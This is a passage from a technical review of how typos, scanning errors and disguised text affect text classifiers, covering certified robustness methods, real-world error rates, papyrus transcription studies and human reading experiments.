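4. The winner can lose at most this share and the runner-up can gain at most this share. The prediction is safe as long as the lead is greater than 2(1 − 0.9^r).

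For a deletion rate q and a lead m, the certified radius is the largest whole number that doesn't exceed log_q(1 − m/2). If 95% of copies vote for the winner and 3% for the runner-up, m is 0.92 and the radius is 5. The paper proves that replacements are the worst case, so the guarantee also covers insertions and deletions. An edit is a change to a whole word, however many letters it affects.

Even a unanimous vote, with a lead of 100%, gives a certified radius of only log_q(1/2). The table compares this maximum with the published results for three collections. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy on unaltered text, in percent, followed by the median certified radius.

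| Words deleted | Ceiling | News topics, 38 words | Film reviews, 231 words | Spam detection, 228 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 93.3; 2 | 89.6; 1 | 97.8; 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7; 3 | 88.3; 2 | 97.8; 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8; 3 | 85.6; 3 | 97.8; 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1; 0 | 68.0; 6 | 84.2; 25 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, the median email had a radius of six edits, the maximum. The film reviews are equally long, but their median radius was only two. According to the paper, the sentiment of a review can depend on one adjective, while tasks such as detecting fake news typically use clues from the whole text. The difference in radius fits the idea that both the length of a text and the spread of evidence within it matter.

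The accuracy figures also show how redundant some texts are. With 95% of the words deleted, which leaves about 11 words in each copy of an average email, a vote over 1,000 copies was as accurate as with 80% deleted. The vote uses far more of the email than any single copy contains, so its accuracy is not that of a classifier that receives one damaged email.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raised the deletion rate with text length because long texts are more redundant. If the average text has 230 words and the basic rate is 90%, their rule deletes 95% of a 460-word text, so both keep about 23 words on average. This increased the mean certified radius by over 50% on average across four tasks, and accuracy on clean text was at most two percentage points lower than with the fixed-rate methods.

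### A linear bound and a bent accuracy curve

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* limits how fast a classifier's scores can change with each character edit. The margin g of a text is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The paper proves that for two texts S and T, the margins can't differ by more than a constant G times the edit distance d between them:

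|g(S) − g(T)| ≤ G × d(S, T)

A text with a positive margin g keeps its label until edits reduce the margin to zero. If each edit reduces it by at most G, the certified radius is g/G, rounded down. For example, if g is 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label.

To find G, the researchers calculate how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference between two inputs and multiply the results. Ordinary training makes G far too large to be useful. On one set of film reviews, a classifier trained this way was 87.2% accurate, but its G was 129 and the method could certify none of its answers. Keeping G at 1 during training reduced accuracy to 66.6% and let the method certify its answers for 7.2% of the reviews.

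The share of texts that the bound certifies does not follow a straight line, even though the bound itself does. One version of the classifier gave these results on a collection of fake and genuine news.

| Character edits allowed | Correct and certified (%) | Points lost per further edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9 | – |
| 1 | 88.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 11.3 |
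| 8 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Certified accuracy at a given number of edits counts the texts whose margins are large enough for that many edits. With G = 1, a text with a margin between 2 and 3 is no longer counted at three edits. The curve would be straight only if equal numbers of texts had margins between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on. Here, the curve bends because most margins lie in the middle of the range, so accuracy falls fastest there.

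Actual accuracy can also plateau, drop suddenly or fall in a straight line when scores change steadily, because it depends only on whether each text's margin is above zero. For example, if every edit lowered every margin by exactly 1, texts that all had margins of 4.5 would keep their correct labels through four edits and lose them all at the fifth.

A real edit also rarely reduces the margin by as much as the bound allows. On news topics, the researchers tried every possible single edit, and 62.1% of articles kept their correct label throughout, compared with the 38.8% that the method could certify. The articles that passed this test averaged 248 characters, compared with 221 for those that failed. Random edits should do even less harm, since some of them leave the margin unchanged or increase it.

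The method covers only convolutional networks, which scan the text a few characters at a time. It doesn't extend to models such as RoBERTa, because it can't account for their tokenisers and because a standard transformer has no finite G.

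## How noisy real text is and how much noise people can read

A degradation curve is most useful over the amounts of noise that real texts contain. Once there is so much noise that people can no longer work out the correct label, a further fall in accuracy doesn't indicate a flaw in the classifier. Both amounts depend on the kind of noise, and real texts contain far fewer ordinary typing errors than it would take to stop people from working out the label.

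### Typed and handwritten text

In large online typing tests, people who copied sentences and corrected their mistakes still left about 1.2% of characters wrong on a computer keyboard and 2.3% on a phone. If these errors were spread evenly over a text, about 7% of six-letter words typed on a keyboard and 13% of those typed on a phone would contain one.

Older counts come from Kukich, in *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (1992).

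| Text | Words misspelt | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| News agency reports | 0.05% | Lower-case words that a spelling program rejected |
| Computer databases | 0.2% | Nonwords |
| University applicants' handwritten essays | 1.5% | All misspellings |
| School students' handwritten essays | 2.5% | All misspellings |
| Deaf people's typed telephone conversations | 5–6% | Nonwords |

Counting only nonwords can miss many misspellings, since 40% of those in the school essays were other real words, such as "he" for "her". Even so, Eger and Benz's lowest noise level, 20% of words, is well above every figure in the table, so most of their curve describes texts with far more errors than people normally leave.

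Most misspelt words contain a single error. According to Kukich, Damerau found in 1964 that about 80% did, and in later counts the share was 94% in the databases and 69% in the school essays. For human typos, edit distance is therefore nearly proportional to the number of misspelt words. If 5% of the words are misspelt, with an average of 1.2 edits each, the edit distance is about 1% of the characters.

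People also seldom get the first letter of a word wrong. Only 1.4% to 7% of the errors in three of the collections that Kukich describes involved the first letter, though 15% of those in the typed conversations did. A program that picks a letter to alter at random would pick the first letter of a six-letter word 17% of the time.

### Scans, transcripts and disguised posts

Scanned text is much noisier. Kukich reports that scanning programs of around 1990 got 7% to 16% of words wrong in everyday use, although manufacturers advertised character error rates as low as 1% to 2%. In a recent collection of scanned text, *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) measured average character error rates of 5.2% for French, 9.9% for English and 28.2% for German.

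*Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (Apostolova and Kreek, 2018) cites a project that built useful models of call-centre conversations from speech transcripts with a word error rate of 40%. The error rate in Agarwal and colleagues' transcripts of news articles reached 67%. Both figures date from the 2000s and are a poor guide to current speech recognisers.

People who want to get past a filter can alter as much of a text as they like, as long as others can still read it. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) lists ten kinds of alteration, drawn from earlier research and public Facebook posts. One puts periods between letters, as in "P.l.e.a.s.e l.i.k.e", and another uses invisible spaces instead. The paper doesn't report how common such posts are.

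They then altered every word of more than two letters in a set of test posts, choosing among the ten kinds at random. The task was to detect posts that beg for likes or comments. BERT's AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.612, cutting its margin over chance by about half. Two simple rules, which delete symbols repeated between letters and turn lookalikes back into ordinary letters, raised BERT's score on the altered posts to 0.649. A classifier based on fastText, which represents words by their letter sequences, gained more from the same rules, rising from 0.635 to 0.751. The test used only one noise level, so it doesn't show how the scores change as more of the text is altered.

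### Real and simulated errors in the same texts

Simulated noise can greatly exaggerate the harm that real errors do. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) studied how accurately a program must read the handwriting on ancient Greek papyri before other programs can classify the texts. Nobody has transcribed most of these papyri.

A study of papyri started with published editions and added scattered errors at exact character error rates of up to 50%. One task was to assign a papyrus to one of four document types, such as letters or records. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1, reflects both missed and false assignments, and gives each type equal weight. The classifier that did best on clean text used sequences of one to five letters and scored 0.909. Its score fell little at error rates up to 10%, but dropped to 0.678 at 20% and to 0.163 at 30%, barely above the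 0.121 for always choosing the most common type.

The researchers explain the collapse by noting that longer sequences, like longer words, are more likely to contain an altered letter. At an error rate of 20%, about half of the three-letter sequences remain intact, but only about a third of the five-letter ones do. The score of a convolutional network, which tolerates small differences, fell gradually and was still 0.466 at an error rate of 30%.

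The curves had different shapes in other tasks. The best program for dating papyri assigned 67.6% of clean texts to the right century. This fell to 60.7%, 49.2% and 33.5% at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, so each increase in errors lowered accuracy more than the one before. In a search by edit distance, the share of relevant documents found fell by about 1.6 points for each percentage point of errors. That decline is almost a straight line, one of the straightest in this research, but it measures search rather than classification.

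Repushko and Chepel then ran a handwriting recogniser on photographs of 373 papyri. Its median character error rate was 22%. For each transcript, they simulated five versions of the same text with exactly the same edit distance. The table gives the macro-F1 for document type on 220 of these papyri.

| Classifier | Clean text | Real transcript | Simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
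| fastText | 0.797 | 0.714 | 0.434 |
| Convolutional network | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.580 |
| ByT5, a language model that reads bytes | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.384 |

The texts and the number of edits were the same, but the first classifier lost 0.04 on real errors and 0.36 on simulated ones. This is unusually direct evidence that edit distance alone doesn't determine the loss. The figures make the recogniser look slightly better than it is, because the comparison left out lines that it missed or read too badly to match with the edition, typically 11% of a papyrus. The researchers also developed the recogniser themselves. Below an error rate of 10%, they found no difference between real and simulated errors in the classification tasks, but they had too few papyri in that range to detect one.

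The simpler method of plotting each papyrus's error rate against classifier accuracy would not have isolated the effect of recognition errors, because the papyri with the most errors also tend to be damaged, short and written in a cursive hand. Fragments of under 20 letters are hard to classify even from a perfect transcript, so some of the lost accuracy would be due to the length of the text. Collections of scanned books or newspapers have the same problem if the worst scans come from older pages with different layouts and topics.

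### Errors that cluster, repeat and enter the training data

Repushko and Chepel believe that real errors did less harm than simulated ones because they came in clusters. In the real transcripts, three quarters of the errors were next to another error, whereas none were in the simulated transcripts. Clusters ruin some words but leave the text between them intact. Of the four-letter sequences in the editions, 60% survived in the real transcripts and only 37% in the simulated ones. A controlled test at an error rate of 20% supports this explanation: grouping the simulated substitutions into runs of two to four letters raised the first classifier's score from 0.678 to 0.828.

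Real errors also repeat. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) found that the character scanning programs misread most often is capital "I", which they read as "1", "l" or "|". They may also read "rn" as "m". In one study that Kukich describes, 58% of typists' wrong letters came from a neighbouring key. A classifier can learn such repeated errors if its training text contains them, as with the garbled short words in Agarwal and colleagues' news articles.

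Training text often contains such errors. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large collection for training language models, includes scanned documents, and its makers trained a separate program to find the scanning errors in them. Simulated errors are not always a good substitute for real ones. In an early version of their study, Repushko and Chepel retrained their classifiers on simulated noise. Retraining helped with simulated errors, but no retrained classifier did better on the real transcripts than its counterpart trained on clean text.

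Apostolova and Kreek reversed the usual experiment by adding noise to the training texts and testing on clean ones. They had found cut-off documents, irrelevant passages and conflicting labels in old company records, and imitated these faults in three collections. At a noise level of 50%, they cut half of the documents to half their length, mixed irrelevant text into half, and changed or contradicted many labels. Three kinds of classifier lost little accuracy in most cases. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 0.62 points for each percentage point of noise, or about 31 points at 50% noise.

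Accuracy fell more slowly at first and then faster, since all nine combinations of classifier and collection had a steeper slope between 0 and 50% noise than between 0 and 25%. The experiment changed texts and labels together, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the texts. Testing on noisy records can also understate a classifier's accuracy on clean ones. At 50% noise, scores were 25% higher on average in the clean test.

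A program can add noise to text by inserting misspellings from a list of errors that people have made. Sperduti and Moreo call this noise hybrid, because the errors are real but their placement is simulated. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), the language model LLaDA solved 76.5% of school mathematics problems with misspellings from a Wikipedia list, but only 37% with swapped characters. The list contains no numerals, so the quantities in each problem stayed intact. Words with no recorded misspelling also stayed unchanged, so the two kinds of noise may have differed in amount.

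Some natural misspellings carry information. Sperduti and Moreo note that people lengthen words such as "wow" for emphasis. A program that rates reviews could use the extra letters as evidence, although edit distance counts each one as an error.

### What noise costs readers

A message that spread online in the early 2000s claimed that jumbled words are easy to read as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested how much swapped letters slow people down in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. Thirty students read 80 sentences with letters swapped in about 40% of the words. One sentence was "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help." Its four swaps count as eight Levenshtein edits, equal to 14% of its character count.

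The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell to 227 with swaps inside words, 189 with swaps at the end and 163 with swaps at the beginning. They answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few of the words.

Rayner and colleagues compare these results with a 1975 experiment that replaced letters instead of swapping them. Every example in the table is two Levenshtein edits from "problem".

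| Change | Example | Reading time, normal = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner letters swapped | probelm | 1.1 |
| Last letters swapped | problme | 1.3 |
| First letters swapped | rpoblem | 1.6 |
| Inner letters replaced by similar ones | pncblem | 2 |
| Last letters replaced by similar ones | problnc | 2 |
| Inner letters replaced by dissimilar ones | prkylem | 3 |
| Last letters replaced by dissimilar ones | problky | 3 |
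| First letters replaced by dissimilar ones | fyoblem | 4 |

The comparison between swaps and replacements is rough because the two experiments may have altered different shares of the words. Within each experiment, though, how much the edits impaired reading clearly depended on their position, and in the older one it also depended on the shape of the new letters. Comprehension also suffered with every kind of replacement except the replacement of inner letters with similar ones. Edit distance is therefore an incomplete measure of difficulty for people as well as for classifiers.

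Swapping two neighbouring letters is a mild form of jumbling. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives a harder example, "rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint", which also keeps the first and last letters in place. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* describes eye-movement research in which people looked at a word for longer when the swapped letters were further apart, and recognised jumbled words more easily in a meaningful sentence. According to *Nomen est omen*, the difficulty also depends on how familiar the word is. The small effect of inner swaps is therefore weak evidence of how well people could read Eger and Benz's fully shuffled words.

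### Where the readable range ends

Noise can slow people's reading without changing how they would label a text. A person who needs twice as long to read an altered review may still have no doubt that it is positive, and a classifier that gets it wrong has then failed. The existing evidence falls short of the best test, which would ask people to label altered texts without seeing the originals, at many levels of noise and for each kind.

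For random typos, the best guide is the judges' ratings in Chen and colleagues' study. The judges accepted 94% of film reviews at an edit distance of 10% of the characters, and 26% at 30%. Linear interpolation between these two results puts the level at which half the texts fail at about 23%. Texts with lookalike letters remained readable at 30%, and invisible characters have no such limit.

It is harder to judge how many missing letters people can cope with. Claude Shannon described an experiment in which six people restored an average of 93% of a text that had lost half of its characters. But the text was a version of the saying "Fact is stranger than fiction", which people could recognise from a few letters. They can probably cope with far fewer missing letters in unfamiliar sentences.

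Classifiers can still assign the right label after far more damage when the errors are clustered. On papyri with character error rates of 20% to 50%, Repushko and Chepel's first classifier scored 93% as high on the real transcripts as on clean text. The transcripts must still have contained enough evidence for a program to identify the document type, even where many words could not be recovered.

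| Noise | Amount in real text | Where readability probably ends |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | About 1–3% of characters | Between 10% and 30% |
| Scanning errors | About 5–28% on average in recent data | Similar if scattered, later if clustered |
| Lookalike letters | The writer's choice | Above 30% |
| Invisible characters | The writer's choice | No limit |

Accidental typing errors are both realistic and readable up to about 3% of characters, or roughly 15% of words. Including better scans extends this range to about 10% of characters. Beyond that, scattered errors soon start to destroy the meaning, and higher error rates matter mainly for poor scans with clustered errors and for deliberately disguised text.

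Classifiers often lose little accuracy at the noise levels typical of typing errors. Going by Chen and colleagues' curves for random typos, an edit distance of 2.3% would lower the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy by about 2.4 points on film reviews and 0.6 on news. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the average accuracy of a classifier called Jev fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points when 10% of the words had typos or when 10% or 20% had mixed noise.

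Such losses can still change a developer's decisions. The classifier Laya was 1.2 points more accurate than Jev on clean English requests, but 2.7 points less accurate under the heaviest mixed noise. The same study looked at systems that accept an answer only when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold, which was set on clean text so that 95% of accepted answers should be right. When accuracy fell by a few points, fewer than 95% of accepted answers were right, because the new mistakes were among them.
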